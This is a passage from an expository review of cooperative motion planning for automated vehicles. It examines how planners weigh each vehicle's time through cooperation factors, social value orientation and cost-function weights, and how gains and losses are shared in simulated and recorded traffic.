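Even when everyone accepts the baseline, adding up gains across vehicles requires deciding how much each vehicle's time counts. The simplest approach is to count every vehicle's seconds equally, but this doesn't treat people equally. A second saved for a bus with forty passengers counts the same as a second saved for a commuter alone in a car or for an ambulance on its way to a heart attack.

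Weights can correct this, but someone has to choose them. Mertens and Buchholz give each vehicle a weight that starts at 1 and rises by 1 for every ten seconds it has spent below 10 km/h. After half a minute of waiting, a car's time counts four times as much as that of a car in free flow. They added the weights so that the planner would not hold some vehicles back forever for the sake of overall efficiency. In six simulated scenarios at a narrowing where one direction has priority, the weighting led the planner to alternate between the two directions. The average wait fell by about 10 per cent, but more vehicles had to stop and fewer got through, because an unbroken stream from the priority side was already the best solution for throughput.

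Franke, Balaghiasefi and colleagues, in *A Cooperative Driver Assistance System*, let each vehicle judge for itself. The authors worked at Volkswagen and include Düring. Each vehicle rates every proposed plan from 0 (no cost) to 1 with its own private cost function, and the group picks the plan with the lowest combined rating. Emergency vehicles and public transport can get extra weight. In their merging example, the merging car cares mostly about driving enjoyment, the truck about efficiency and the other car about comfort, apart from safety, which all three weight fully. These are the ratings for two of the three plans they compared:

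| | Truck changes lane | Truck speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Merging car | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truck | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Other car | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Sum | 1.23 | 1.10 |
| Sum of squares | 0.58 | 0.69 |

The plain sum favours speeding up, but the sum of squares favours the lane change because squaring penalises the merging car's 0.80 heavily. The paper prints 0.44 for the first sum of squares, which doesn't match its own ratings, but the ranking is the same.

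The common range has the same weakness as ETSI's scale, because each vehicle's own cost function determines what its numbers mean. The sum of squares also reintroduces the baseline problem. Suppose the other car's manufacturer sets its zero differently, so the car reports 0.3 more for every plan. The plain sum still favours speeding up by the same margin. But the sums of squares become 0.94 and 0.88, so this rule switches to speeding up too, although nobody's preferences have changed. A plain sum only requires a point to be the same size in every car, while a sum of squares also requires the cars to use the same zero.

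### The exchange rates in Knies's cost function

Knies avoids private ratings by scoring every vehicle with the same weighted sum. Its terms are the seconds lost relative to the desired speed, the energy absorbed by the brakes, the number of lane changes, and the time spent too close to the vehicle in front to avoid a crash if it brakes suddenly. The weights are 1 per second, 1.7 · 10⁻⁶ per joule, 0.1 per lane change and 10¹⁰⁰ for safety. The safety weight is so large that no saving of time or energy can make up for an unsafe moment. Under the other weights, one lost second counts as much as about 590 kilojoules of braking energy or ten lane changes.

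Knies found that none of the earlier papers he reviewed justified their weights, apart from putting safety far above everything else. His own method is at least transparent. He picked situations in which two terms conflict, decided what the car should do, and adjusted the weight until the car did it. For the lane-change weight, he used a car that catches up with another at about 120 km/h and should overtake if its desired speed is roughly 3 km/h higher. For the energy weight, he used a car that is above its desired speed of 120 km/h and should coast down to it without braking.

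The earlier paper *How to Measure Cooperation* (Fank, Diermeyer and Knies, 2019) tested such a cost function on three versions of one traffic scenario and reported that the function identified the best one. This is a reasonable check that the function behaves sensibly, but it can't show that anyone values a second at 590 kilojoules.

Knies set these weights by looking at one car at a time, but the planner uses them to choose between vehicles. A judgement about when a car should coast therefore affects whether a car or a truck gives way. The function uses a mass of 1,545 kg for every car and 24.4 tonnes for every truck. If each brakes sharply from 80 to 70 km/h, the energy term is about 0.15 for the car and 2.4 for the truck. A second of delay counts the same for both, but the planner would delay a car by two extra seconds to avoid making a truck brake like this once.

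Knies gives all cars the same mass because otherwise a light car would always have to brake for a heavy one, which would be unfair to the people in it. He also ignores the energy that electric cars recover when braking, since counting it would make them brake more often than others. The people in a car that always has to brake for trucks could make the same complaint. The truck does waste more energy by braking, but Knies doesn't accept that justification among cars.

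## The cooperation factor: how much a planner weighs the others

A planner that can score a trajectory for every vehicle still has to decide how much the other vehicles' scores count beside its own. Kurzer and colleagues give each vehicle *i* a cooperation factor λ for this purpose, as Lenz, Kessler and Knoll had done in a motorway planner in 2016. The vehicle maximises

$$r^i_{\text{coop}} = r^i + \lambda^i \sum_{j \neq i} r^j$$

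where *r* is a vehicle's reward, the utility it collects at each step of a plan. A vehicle with λ = 0 ignores the others. With λ = 1 it counts their reward as fully as its own, so it maximises total utility. In the paper on their sister planner, Kurzer and colleagues write only that λ should be above 0 if the decisions are to be cooperative, which leaves almost the whole range open.

### What a given λ will accept

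Suppose a plan makes the vehicle lose L and the others gain G. The vehicle's score changes by −L + λG, which is positive only if λ is greater than L/G. In plan A of the running example, the main-lane car brakes and loses one second while the merging car gains eleven, so the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. Even a rather selfish planner would brake if the only alternative were for both cars to hesitate.

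But the main-lane car has two other options, and it does better under both of them:

| | Main-lane car's score | Merging car's score |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A: main-lane car brakes | −1 + 11λ | 11 − λ |
| Plan B: main-lane car changes lane | 2 + 6λ | 6 + 2λ |
| Plan C: main-lane car speeds up | 3 + 3λ | 3 + 3λ |

The main-lane car chooses C when its λ is below 1/3, B between 1/3 and 0.6, and A above 0.6. Each limit is the time the main-lane car loses by switching plans divided by the time the merging car gains. Switching from C to B delays the main-lane car by one second and saves the merging car three, while switching from B to A delays the main-lane car by three seconds and saves the merging car five. A car with λ = 0.2 would rate plan A above the reference, but would never choose it while B or C is possible.

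These thresholds assume that the car knows how much the other one gains. Since λ multiplies the others' reward, halving the estimate of that reward has the same effect as halving λ. A main-lane car with λ = 0.5 that underestimates the merging car's gains by half acts like a car with λ = 0.25 and chooses C instead of B. The formula also adds up the rewards of all the other vehicles, so at λ = 0.5, four of them together count twice as much as the car itself.

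### When two planners choose different plans

The merging car prefers plan B to plan A only if its λ is above 5/3, so for every value from 0 to 1 it plans to go first, with the main-lane car braking. If the main-lane car has a λ of 0.2, it plans to speed up and go first itself. Both cars then head for the same piece of road, and each car's plan requires the other to fall back. The mismatch is less dangerous if the main-lane car has a λ of 0.5, because it then changes lane and leaves the road clear for the merging car.

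Two cars with the same λ can still choose different plans. When both use 0.5, the main-lane car chooses B and the merging car chooses A, because each gives the other's time half the weight of its own. The cars are sure to agree only if they rank all joint plans the same way. The merging car maximises $r_2 + \lambda_2 r_1$. Dividing by λ₂ leaves its ranking unchanged and gives $r_1 + r_2/\lambda_2$, which matches the main-lane car's aim, $r_1 + \lambda_1 r_2$, exactly when λ₁ = 1/λ₂. The two factors therefore have to multiply to 1. If the main-lane car has a λ of 0.5, the merging car needs a λ of 2, which means valuing the other driver's time at twice its own. Both would then choose plan B.

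Of the pairs between 0 and 1, only 1 and 1 satisfies this condition. This is a practical argument for equal weights, whether or not they lead to equal shares.

### Estimated, negotiated and equal weights

In 2017, Burger and colleagues distinguished three levels of cooperation in driving, partly because they saw the danger of contradictory manoeuvres. At the lowest level, cooperative planning, each vehicle estimates the others' utilities from its own sensor data and sets its own weights for them, so every vehicle has its own biased version of total utility. At the second level, negotiated cooperation, the vehicles share their possible manoeuvres and the utility of each. This removes most of the estimation error, but each vehicle still sets its own weights, though it may agree to give the others more weight in return for something. At the highest level, collaboration, all utilities count equally.

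Suppose the main-lane car has a λ of 0.5 and its initial estimate captures only half of the merging car's gains. If the cars rely on estimates alone, the main-lane car prepares for plan C while the merging car prepares for plan A. Once they exchange their actual figures, the main-lane car offers plan B. Plan A would be better for the merging car, but B saves it six seconds compared with hesitating, so it has good reason to accept. With equal weights, they drive plan A, which takes the main-lane driver three seconds longer than B and saves the merging driver five. The driver with the right of way therefore has reason to prefer negotiation, while the merging driver has reason to prefer equal weights.

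Burger and colleagues knew of no demonstration of negotiated cooperation with real vehicles when they wrote their paper. Leiva Ricart and Domingo Mateu have since had two cars negotiate a cut-in on a proving ground.

### Inside the 2018 planner

The continuous-action planner by Kurzer and colleagues works without radio, so it belongs to the lowest of these levels. It treats driving as a series of steps in which all vehicles choose their actions at the same time, without knowing what the others will choose. The combined actions determine what happens next and each vehicle's reward.

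An action specifies a change in speed and a sideways shift for the car to complete by the end of the step. The planner connects the start and end with a smooth curve and checks that a car could physically drive it. The reward falls when a vehicle departs from its desired speed or lane, accelerates strongly or changes lane. Collisions and leaving the drivable area bring further penalties.

To look several steps ahead, the planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from the Go program AlphaGo. It builds a tree of possible futures from the present situation. In each round, it follows the most promising branch, adds an untried action, simulates the rest of the journey up to a time limit, and uses the result to update the value of every choice along the way. As these values are updated, the planner spends more of its search on good branches.

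A car can choose only its own action, so the planner keeps a separate value for each action of each vehicle instead of one for each combination. According to the paper on the sister planner, the value of an action is its average score over all combinations that include it, weighted by how often the search has tried them. Suppose the main-lane car brakes in 40 of the search's trials. In 30 of these the merging car goes ahead and the average score is 10; in the other 10 it waits and the average is −2. Braking then has a value of (300 − 20)/40 = 7. As the search finds that the merging car does better by going ahead, it tries waiting less often, and the value of braking rises towards 10. The main-lane car's estimate therefore reflects what the other driver would want to do.

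This also saves a lot of computation. Six vehicles with ten actions each have a million combinations but only 60 separate values, and the search can move on to the next step once each vehicle has tried each of its own actions. But such a search does not always settle on an equilibrium, a combination in which no vehicle could do better by changing only its own action, so Kurzer and colleagues mix some random choices into the sister planner's search.

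Continuous actions add another difficulty because a planner can't try infinitely many speeds and positions. It starts with a small set of actions and adds more to a situation as the search returns to it. It sorts them into nine groups, such as "brake" or "accelerate and move left", and counts the result of one action partly toward others that are nearly the same. At first it adds actions very different from those already tried, and later it adds ones close to the best. In one test scene, a plain random search showed no connection between where it had explored and what it chose. With all the improvements switched on, the search concentrated on the area around the lane change it finally selected.

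Kurzer and colleagues then compared two assumptions about the other vehicles: that they hold their speed, or that they cooperate. In the bottleneck scenario, parked cars narrow the road, and two oncoming cars can pass at the same time only if one moves to the right. The car that expected no help braked heavily and waited. With cooperation, both cars slowed only slightly. In the merge scenario, a car has to pass a parked vehicle by merging into a lane with two other cars. Without help, it had to slow almost to a stop. With cooperation, the front car sped up a little, the rear car slowed down a little, and the merging car moved in between them.

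This evaluation was qualitative. It compared how far each vehicle departed from its desired speed, on the reasoning that smaller deviations mean higher total utility, and left a thorough quantitative analysis to later work. The scenarios provide good evidence against assuming that all other drivers hold their speed. They provide much less evidence about λ, because they compared two beliefs about the other drivers, and in the cooperative runs those drivers did cooperate.

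### Changing the weight in a symmetric encounter

*Linear Differential Games for Cooperative Behavior Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Kessler, Esterle and Knoll, 2020) tests the weight directly. Its λ is the weight of the planning car's own cost, and the other vehicles share the rest, so a higher λ means less cooperation. It is written *w* here to avoid confusion with the cooperation factor. A car with *w* = 1 is egoistic. With two cars, *w* = 0.5 means equal weights, and the cooperation factor in Kurzer's sense is (1 − *w*)/*w*.

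Two cars approach each other on a two-lane road, and both want to drive along the middle of it. The planner computes both trajectories together and minimises the weighted sum of their costs, which consist of squared distances from the middle and a penalty for jerky driving. The paper lists each car's cost after multiplying it by its weight, so a car that fares badly because its weight is low appears to have a low cost. Dividing by the weights gives the costs that the cars actually bear:

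| *w* of first car | Its λ in Kurzer's sense | First car's cost | Second car's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 8,990 | 5,080 | 14,070 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 7,050 | 5,420 | 12,470 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5,550 | 6,760 | 12,310 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 5,420 | 7,040 | 12,470 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 5,080 | 8,990 | 14,060 |

Equal weights give the lowest total, as expected. At *w* = 0.9 the first car is about 470 points better off than at 0.5, but the second is about 2,230 worse off and the total is 14 per cent higher. Moderate bias has much less effect on the total, which varies by little more than one per cent between 0.3 and 0.7, even though the car that does better at one end of that range does worse at the other.

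The cars fare unequally even at *w* = 0.5, with the first returning to the middle of the road at step 14 of the plan and the second at step 17. The situation is symmetric, so the mirror image of this plan has the same total, and the solver returned one of the two. If each car ran its own copy of the planner, one might get this plan and the other its mirror image. Equal weights therefore guarantee agreement only when a single plan is best.

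Kessler and colleagues also simulated a race in which one car used the planner and the other just followed the ideal line. With *w* below 0.1, the planning car never overtook, although it had the higher top speed. With *w* above 0.85, it eventually caused a crash, because the planner uses the same weights to predict the other car's behavior. If the other car's cost hardly counts, the best joint plan has that car moving out of the way, and the planner predicts that it will. Kurzer's formula gives each vehicle its own λ, so a planner can act selfishly and still predict that the others will too.

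### Social value orientation

Many planners express the same weight as an angle. Social value orientation is a measure from psychology of how people trade off their own benefit against that of others. Buckman, Karaman and Rus (2023), in *Studying the Impact of Semi-Cooperative Drivers on Overall Highway Flow*, credit Schwarting and others with first using it to model human drivers, in 2019. For two vehicles, a driver with angle θ maximises

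$$V = \cos\theta \cdot R_{\text{own}} + \sin\theta \cdot R_{\text{other}}$$

Dividing by cos θ turns this into Kurzer's formula with λ = tan θ. An egoistic driver has an angle of 0°, and a prosocial driver, who weights both rewards equally, has an angle of 45°. In the running example, the main-lane car would switch from plan C to B at about 18° and from B to A at about 31°.

The angle covers attitudes that a λ between 0 and 1 does not. At 90° drivers care only about the other person, and at negative angles they accept a loss to harm someone. *SocialTraj* (2025), which uses the angle to predict trajectories, associates angles above 270° with blocking manoeuvres.

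With more than two vehicles, the two formulas weigh rewards differently. Buckman and colleagues add up one such expression for every other vehicle, so the driver's own reward is counted each time. With four other vehicles, a driver at 45° counts their own reward four times and each other driver's once. This is equivalent to a λ of 0.25 for each other vehicle in Kurzer's formula, so a "prosocial" driver in heavy traffic gives their own reward much more weight than they would if they were maximising total utility.

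Two cars agree when their values of λ multiply to 1, which happens exactly when their angles add up to 90°. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, found the same sum in human behaviour. They had 96 people play a computer game in which one player controlled a pedestrian and the other a car, and both wanted to cross first without colliding. Over 3,456 encounters, the sum of the players' angles quickly approached 90° when coordination went smoothly. It stayed below 90° in collisions, where neither player yielded. The sum rises above 90° when both hold back, so more consideration on both sides can make an encounter worse.

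Yang and colleagues explain this by complementary roles, in which one player claims priority and the other yields. It also follows from the algebra that two such players would rank the joint plans alike. However, the researchers recalculated the angles at each moment from the state of the game, so an angle may describe who is yielding at that moment rather than a lasting attitude that explains the yielding.

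*SocialDriveGen* (2025) objects that a driver can weigh another driver's safety and comfort but not their whole reward, because the other driver's goals are usually hidden. The objection has less force in a merge, where anyone can see that a car is running out of road, though the main-lane driver still can't tell how urgent the other driver's trip is.

### Planners of 2025 and 2026

The planners described so far are several years old, but the cooperation factor is still in use. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent MCTS for Safety-Critical Coordination in Mixed-Autonomy Roundabouts*, combine it with a tree search that cuts off unsafe branches early. A vehicle's reward is

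$$R_i = \frac{Q_i^{\text{self}} + \lambda_i Q_i^{\text{other}}}{1 + \lambda_i (N-1)}$$

where N is the number of automated vehicles. The denominator keeps the reward from growing with their number, and doesn't change which plan a given vehicle ranks highest. The term for the others includes their safety, efficiency and lane position but leaves out their comfort, so making someone brake hard counts only through the other terms. The planner assumes a λ of, for example, 0.4 for human drivers. In the running example, such a driver would change lane. At 0.3 the same driver would speed up, so a small error in this assumption could lead a merging car to expect the wrong manoeuvre.

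In simulations with four automated cars, the version with the deepest search had no collisions, compared with 11 and 16 per cent for two game-theoretic planners. With four human-driven cars added, the collision rates were 2 per cent for that version and 29 and 33 per cent for the other two planners. Planning took about 58 milliseconds per decision, fast enough for real-time use. These figures compare whole planners with different safety checks, so they don't isolate the effect of λ.

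*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) uses a similar weight, called "consideration", for two small vehicles travelling together. It sets the weight to 0.5, halfway between caring only about oneself and caring only about the partner. Outside trajectory planning, *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026) makes a car choose its route by its own travel time plus β times the delay it causes everyone else. The paper finds that delay by simulating the same traffic without the car. Sun and colleagues also tried the car's absence as a reference point. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) uses the angle to weigh a car's own delay against its cost to others at a bottleneck.

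Other recent systems learn to drive by self-play, in which one policy controls all the cars in a simulation and so practises against copies of itself. *TerraTransfer* (2026) and its successor *TerraTransfer++* (2026) draw new reward weights for every car in every episode and give them to the policy as input, so it learns to drive in many styles. *CounterPlay* (2026) selects one of these styles for deployment by fixing the weights. The two TerraTransfer papers list reward terms such as reaching the goal, avoiding collisions, comfort and obeying traffic rules, but neither lists another vehicle's reward.

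Such a car may still give way, because a collision would harm it too. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) confirmed that varying the weights changes how cars drive, but found that its cars lacked an incentive to stop at stop signs. Courtesy that delays a car and prevents no collision seems to need an incentive as well. Some training methods supply one. *COIN* (2026) adds the average reward of all vehicles to each car's own, and *Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information for Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) defines a cooperative reward as the sum over vehicles within communication range.

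Giving the others no weight need not make the total outcome much worse. *How Bad is Selfish Driving?* (2022) derives a limit on how much worse selfish equilibria can be than the best total, depending on how personal concerns such as comfort compare with shared ones such as driving too close together. Where that limit is small, cars can plan selfishly without estimating how cooperative the others are. In the running example, a main-lane car with λ = 0 chooses plan C, which still achieves six of the possible ten seconds as long as the merging car pulls in behind it.

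In *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues, 2025), each car minimises its own cost, and the planner uses weights only to choose among Nash equilibria, joint plans in which no car would gain by changing its plan alone. At a simulated crossing, car 1 goes first if its weight is at least 0.5, and otherwise car 2 does. Restricting the choice to equilibria does not protect a car from losses relative to the reference point. Plan A can be an equilibrium too, because once the merging car is certain to go first, braking is the best the main-lane car can do.

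The cars also have to pick the same equilibrium. When Engle and colleagues let the cars follow different equilibria, they mostly collided. Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, found that two cars succeeded in every run when set on the same equilibrium and failed in every run when set on different ones. They point out that cars with identical software can also fail, and mention reports of driverless cars from one company blocking each other in narrow junctions and car parks. If both cars run the same program in a symmetric situation, both wait or both go.

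Their remedy is to postpone the choice. Each car keeps a number for how strongly it leans towards going first or second, and updates it according to how the other car moves. The neutral position is unstable, so a slight difference between the cars quickly grows until they have opposite roles. In simulation, a car using this method merged safely in all 100 trials against cars holding a random fixed speed, and in all 100 against cars using the same method with a random bias. The guarantee holds only if the other driver will accept one of the workable plans.

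The method gets two cars to agree on a plan, but it does not weigh their losses. If one car has already committed to a role, the flexible car takes the other. A manufacturer could exploit this by programming its cars to commit early to going first, and cars that adapt would then always give way to them.

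## Who gains and who loses in simulated and recorded traffic

A figure for traffic as a whole doesn't show whether the same vehicles lose every time. Hyldmar, He and Prorok (2019), in *A Fleet of Miniature Cars for Experiments in Cooperative Driving*, drove 16 cars at 1:24 scale around an indoor two-lane track. In the cooperative mode, a car that needed to change lane signalled this to neighbouring cars, which braked or sped up as if it were already in the new lane. They reacted more strongly when the lane change was more urgent. Mertens and colleagues put the increase in throughput at 35 per cent compared with selfish driving.

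These were physical cars, and even the "selfish" ones, in their normal setting, gave a lane change's effect on the cars behind half as much weight as its effect on themselves. The tracking system recorded every car's position 100 times a second, but the 35 per cent figure is for the whole track, so it would not show whether one car kept braking for others and never received a gap itself.

### Measuring how delay is spread

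*FairSCOSCA* (2026) is a more detailed example, although it deals with traffic lights rather than negotiating cars. It simulates a main road and its side roads, and reports the total delay, the average and longest delays per vehicle, and the Gini coefficient of the delays. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is 0 if every vehicle has the same delay and approaches 1 if a single vehicle has all the delay.

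The paper also compares vehicles by where they started. Under every controller tested, vehicles from the side roads fared worse than those from the main road. One version of the new controller narrowed the gap but did not close it. The results are mixed when delay is divided by distance driven, so whether side-road vehicles are treated unfairly depends partly on whether fairness is judged by delay per trip or per kilometre. A planner that maximises total utility could easily put side-road vehicles at a similar disadvantage, since keeping the busier stream moving can raise the total.

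None of these measures shows whether a vehicle has lost anything by cooperating. In the running example of the merge, suppose that hesitating delays the main-lane car by 4 seconds and the merging car by 12. The three plans then give these delays:

| | Main-lane car | Merging car | Total | Longest delay | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: both hesitate | 4 s | 12 s | 16 s | 12 s | 0.25 |
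| Plan A: main-lane car brakes | 5 s | 1 s | 6 s | 5 s | 0.33 |
| Plan B: main-lane car changes lane | 2 s | 6 s | 8 s | 6 s | 0.25 |
| Plan C: main-lane car speeds up | 1 s | 9 s | 10 s | 9 s | 0.40 |

Plan A has the lowest total and maximum delay, but it is the only plan that leaves a car worse off than before. Plan C saves both cars three seconds but has the highest Gini coefficient, because the difference between them remains 8 seconds and is now a larger share of a smaller total. Measures of delay describe how evenly the waiting is spread, but each vehicle must be compared with the reference point to show which vehicles an improvement left worse off.

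*Intervention Strategies for Fairness and Efficiency at Autonomous Single-Intersection Traffic Flows* (Ghori, Adil and colleagues, 2025) measures fairness by comparing the order in which vehicles cross with the order in which they arrived. The simulated junction has no traffic lights, and a central controller decides who crosses when. In one example, the sixth and seventh vehicles to arrive cross in seventh and ninth place, while the eighth and ninth cross in sixth and eighth. This comparison shows which vehicles were overtaken, but not how much time they lost, which may be half a second or ten seconds per place. The shifts always add up to zero, whether or not the new order saves time overall. It often does, because vehicles from the same road can cross in a tight group. Keeping strictly to the order of arrival breaks up these groups, so it is fairer by this measure but less efficient.

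### Results by role on German motorways

Knies compared each vehicle's cost with and without cooperation. He selected groups of up to four neighbouring vehicles from drone recordings of German motorways, leaving out traffic that averaged less than 60 km/h. From the recorded positions and speeds, he simulated the next 20 seconds in three ways. In the first, the vehicles only reacted to each other, following the car in front and changing lane by fixed rules. In the second, each vehicle made its own plan without radio, predicting what the others would do. In the third, a central planner searched for the best joint plan, to represent perfect communication. Both planning methods gave the other vehicles' costs full weight.

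In one of these situations, a car is catching up with a slower one while two much faster cars approach in the next lane. Under the reactive model, the first car pulls out at once, so both fast cars have to brake and move over. Under the central planner, it waits about 12 seconds until they have passed. Waiting raises its own cost by 1.3 points on Knies's scale, but the total cost falls from 6.4 to 2.9.

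Knies kept a scenario only if central planning left one vehicle worse off than reactive driving did and the total gain was at least as large as that vehicle's loss. This left 2,255 scenarios from just over 16 hours of recordings. Their average total cost was 1.20 with reactive driving, 0.67 with decentralised planning and 0.53 with central planning. Decentralised planning, which works without radio, therefore achieved 79 per cent of the reduction that central planning did.

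For the results by role, he sorted the vehicles in each scenario by how much their cost changed compared with reactive driving:

| | Decentralised planning | Central planning |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle that gained most | −0.56 | −0.66 |
| Second vehicle | −0.12 | −0.15 |
| Third vehicle | about 0 | about 0 |
| Vehicle that lost | +0.13 | +0.14 |

The gains were 5.2 times the loss with decentralised planning and 5.8 times with central planning. One vehicle received most of the benefit, one bore the loss, and the other two were hardly affected. Central planning added 0.13 points to the gains and 0.01 to the loss, so nearly all the benefit of better coordination went to the vehicles that were already gaining. Knies explains that the helpers were just as willing to cooperate without radio, but that with it the others knew about the help earlier and could make better use of it.

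The average loss was small, equivalent to about a seventh of a second of delay or slightly more than one lane change. The benefits were also modest. Over 100 km made up entirely of such scenarios, central planning would save 27 seconds per vehicle, less than one per cent of travel time, and add 13 lane changes. The saving would be smaller in ordinary traffic, which includes quieter stretches. The central planner also needed about six minutes of computing time for each 20-second scenario, so a real-time system would probably do somewhat worse.

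This result is partly due to how Knies selected the scenarios. Every scenario has a loser because he discarded those without one. And if the net gain across all vehicles has to be at least as large as the helper's loss, the other vehicles must gain at least twice what the helper loses. The ratios of 5.2 and 5.8 are well above this minimum, but they don't show how often the best joint plan requires a sacrifice in ordinary traffic. Knies infers from them that a vehicle could rationally cooperate even if it gave the others' costs only a fifth of the weight of its own. That holds for the average scenario, but in one that only just qualified, the vehicle would need a cooperation factor of about 0.5.

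The vehicle that lost is whichever one did worst in each scenario, so the table does not show whether particular drivers lose more often. The manoeuvres give a better indication. On stretches without a slip road, the helper was a slower vehicle making way for a faster one in about 93 per cent of the scenarios. It moved to the right to let the faster vehicle pass in 86 per cent, and sped up or held back for it in another 7 per cent. A driver who prefers 110 km/h among others who prefer 130 would often be the helper and would rarely meet anyone who could return the favour, although each loss is tiny. German law requires drivers to keep right, so if the reference point were law-abiding driving, some of these moves might count as a duty rather than a sacrifice.

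Few of these results involve merging, since only 16 scenarios came from stretches with a slip road. The helper moved left in nine of them, much as in plan B, and simply braked in only two, as in plan A.

Knies concludes that on average all road users clearly benefit from cooperation. Vehicles gained about 0.17 points on average, but the simulations ended after 20 seconds and did not follow any driver into the next encounter.

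### Altruistic cars among human drivers

On real roads, automated cars will share the gains and losses with human drivers. In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2022) simulated a motorway merge with both automated and human-driven cars. The automated cars learned by trial and error, with a reward that combined their own performance with that of the vehicles around them. The researchers designed the merge to succeed only if all the automated cars helped.

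When these cars were egoistic, a human-driven merging car usually failed to merge. When they were altruistic, merges succeeded more often and crashes were rarer. The best results came from a setting between pure egoism and pure altruism.

Helping had drawbacks for the cars that did it. In a sample run, one automated car slowed down and moved left to open a gap, while the other automated cars accelerated and used more energy. After the merge, the car that had opened the gap was blocked by a human-driven car in its new lane and had to change lanes again.

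Toghi and colleagues question their own result because a car that slows down to let one vehicle merge also holds up everyone behind it. To check whether the slowdown was worthwhile, they compared the average distance vehicles covered, and found that both human-driven and automated cars got farther than when the automated cars were egoistic. They argue that the slowdown affects only a limited number of vehicles because gaps in the queue absorb it.

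This is good evidence that neither group's gain made the other worse off, but weaker evidence about individual vehicles. The average for automated cars combines the car that opened the gap with those that only had to speed up, so the first may have lost while the group gained. The human drivers directly behind it may also have lost, as they slowed down without having chosen to help anyone. Part of the extra distance may also come from avoided crashes. In this simulation, a merging car could not stop, so it hit the barrier at the end of the slip road if it failed to merge. A real driver would usually brake and wait, so a refusal to help would do much less harm.

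Toghi and colleagues also tested a clannish version, in which automated cars gave weight to each other's interests but not to those of human drivers. A human-driven car trying to merge failed in most runs, as it did among egoistic cars. The automated cars were cooperative in both the altruistic and clannish versions, and the human driver's chances depended on whether the cars also gave weight to human drivers' interests.

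A car also gives up less speed to help another when it gets earlier notice that help is needed. Bischoff, Schiegg and colleagues (2020), in *What Cooperation Costs*, simulated a junction in the German town of Aschaffenburg where cars turning left need a gap in the oncoming traffic. Close to the junction, an oncoming car had to slow down by about 6 m/s (22 km/h) on average to make room. At a distance of 150 metres, less than 1 m/s was enough. These figures compare speeds at the end of each planned trajectory, so they leave out any braking that the car makes up for by speeding up again. The simulated cars planned the manoeuvres but did not carry them out.

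An early request puts more risk on the helper. Radio messages often get lost over longer distances. Queues also made arrival times hard to predict. For some cars, the time needed to cover the last 150 metres had a standard deviation of about 25 seconds. A car may therefore lose time by slowing down for another that is still stuck in a queue, without helping anyone. The roles in this scenario are also fixed, since the oncoming cars all drive straight on and only give help.

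### Cars and trucks on the I-80

The evidence from recorded human driving is much more limited. Chen, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Evidence and Quantification of Cooperation of Driving Agents in Mixed Traffic Flow*, analysed 45 minutes of recordings from the I-80 motorway in Emeryville, California. They used only the three middle lanes, where they could assume drivers change lanes mainly to go faster.

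Chen and colleagues apply their idea of cooperation to cars and trucks as groups. Cars on this road kept longer gaps behind trucks than behind other cars. If cars and trucks separate into different parts of the road, fewer cars follow trucks, and both groups may be able to drive faster. Chen and colleagues first estimated how fast everyone would go if cars and trucks were fully mixed. They counted a moment as cooperative if neither group's average speed was below this estimate and at least one group's was above it.

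This test is stricter than requiring a rise in total utility, because it rules out any plan that slows one group down. But it is much looser in that it doesn't require anyone to help knowingly and willingly, as Düring and Pascheka do, and it allows an individual car to lose time while cars as a group gain it. About 14 per cent of the moments passed, though some of those passes may be noise, because the speed models behind the estimate were typically off by several miles per hour.

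To see who benefited, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the road's width each group would need just to keep up the speed of mixed traffic. Whatever is left over is the surplus from cooperation. It averaged 15 per cent of the width in the cooperative moments. The groups divide it as follows:

$$p_{\text{cars}} = p^*_{\text{cars}} + \lambda s, \qquad p_{\text{trucks}} = p^*_{\text{trucks}} + (1-\lambda)s$$

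Here *p* is the share of the width that a group has, *p*\* is the share it needs, and *s* is the surplus. In this formula, λ is the part of the surplus that goes to the cars, not a cooperation factor. A λ of 0.81 best fitted the observed speeds, so cars took about 12 of the 15 percentage points of surplus and trucks took 3.

Cars received most of the surplus, but trucks received almost six times as much relative to their share of the traffic. The data contained 1,401 cars and 39 trucks. If each truck counts as one and a half cars because of its size, cars made up 96 per cent of the traffic and trucks 4 per cent. Dividing each group's share of the surplus by its share of the traffic gives 0.84 for cars and 4.82 for trucks, where 1 would be a proportional share. The paper's equity metric is the difference between these two numbers, 3.98, and would be 0 if both groups received their proportional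 share.

Chen and colleagues suggest that trucks can claim space more aggressively because they are large and heavy, and that their longer gaps may also play a part. They tested neither explanation. A planner with Knies's cost function would also favour trucks, but no planner was involved on the I-80.

The size of the imbalance is very uncertain. Trucks made up so little of the traffic that a slight error in the split changes their result a lot. If the cars' part of the surplus were five percentage points higher, the figure for trucks would drop from 4.8 to about 3.6. Repeating the estimate on different subsets of the data gave similar splits, but all the subsets came from the same 45 minutes on the same stretch of road. The model also depends on how closely trucks follow other trucks, and the recordings contained only three such pairs.

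The direction of the result is somewhat more secure, since the cars' part would have to be 0.96 instead of 0.81 for the split to be proportional. However, this advantage is in road width, and the paper does not convert it into time. A larger share for trucks also does not mean that cars lost anything, because cooperation included only moments when neither group was slower than in mixed traffic.

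## Fairness within a single manoeuvre

Chen and colleagues judged the split between cars and trucks on the I-80 against each group's share of the traffic. A planner for a merge also needs a standard of fairness. The simplest is to weight every vehicle equally, as Burger and colleagues do at their highest level of cooperation. Equal weights lead to plan A, in which the main-lane car brakes and loses one second while the merging car gains eleven. The merging car therefore gets 110 per cent of the net gain of ten seconds, and the main-lane car gets minus 10 per cent.

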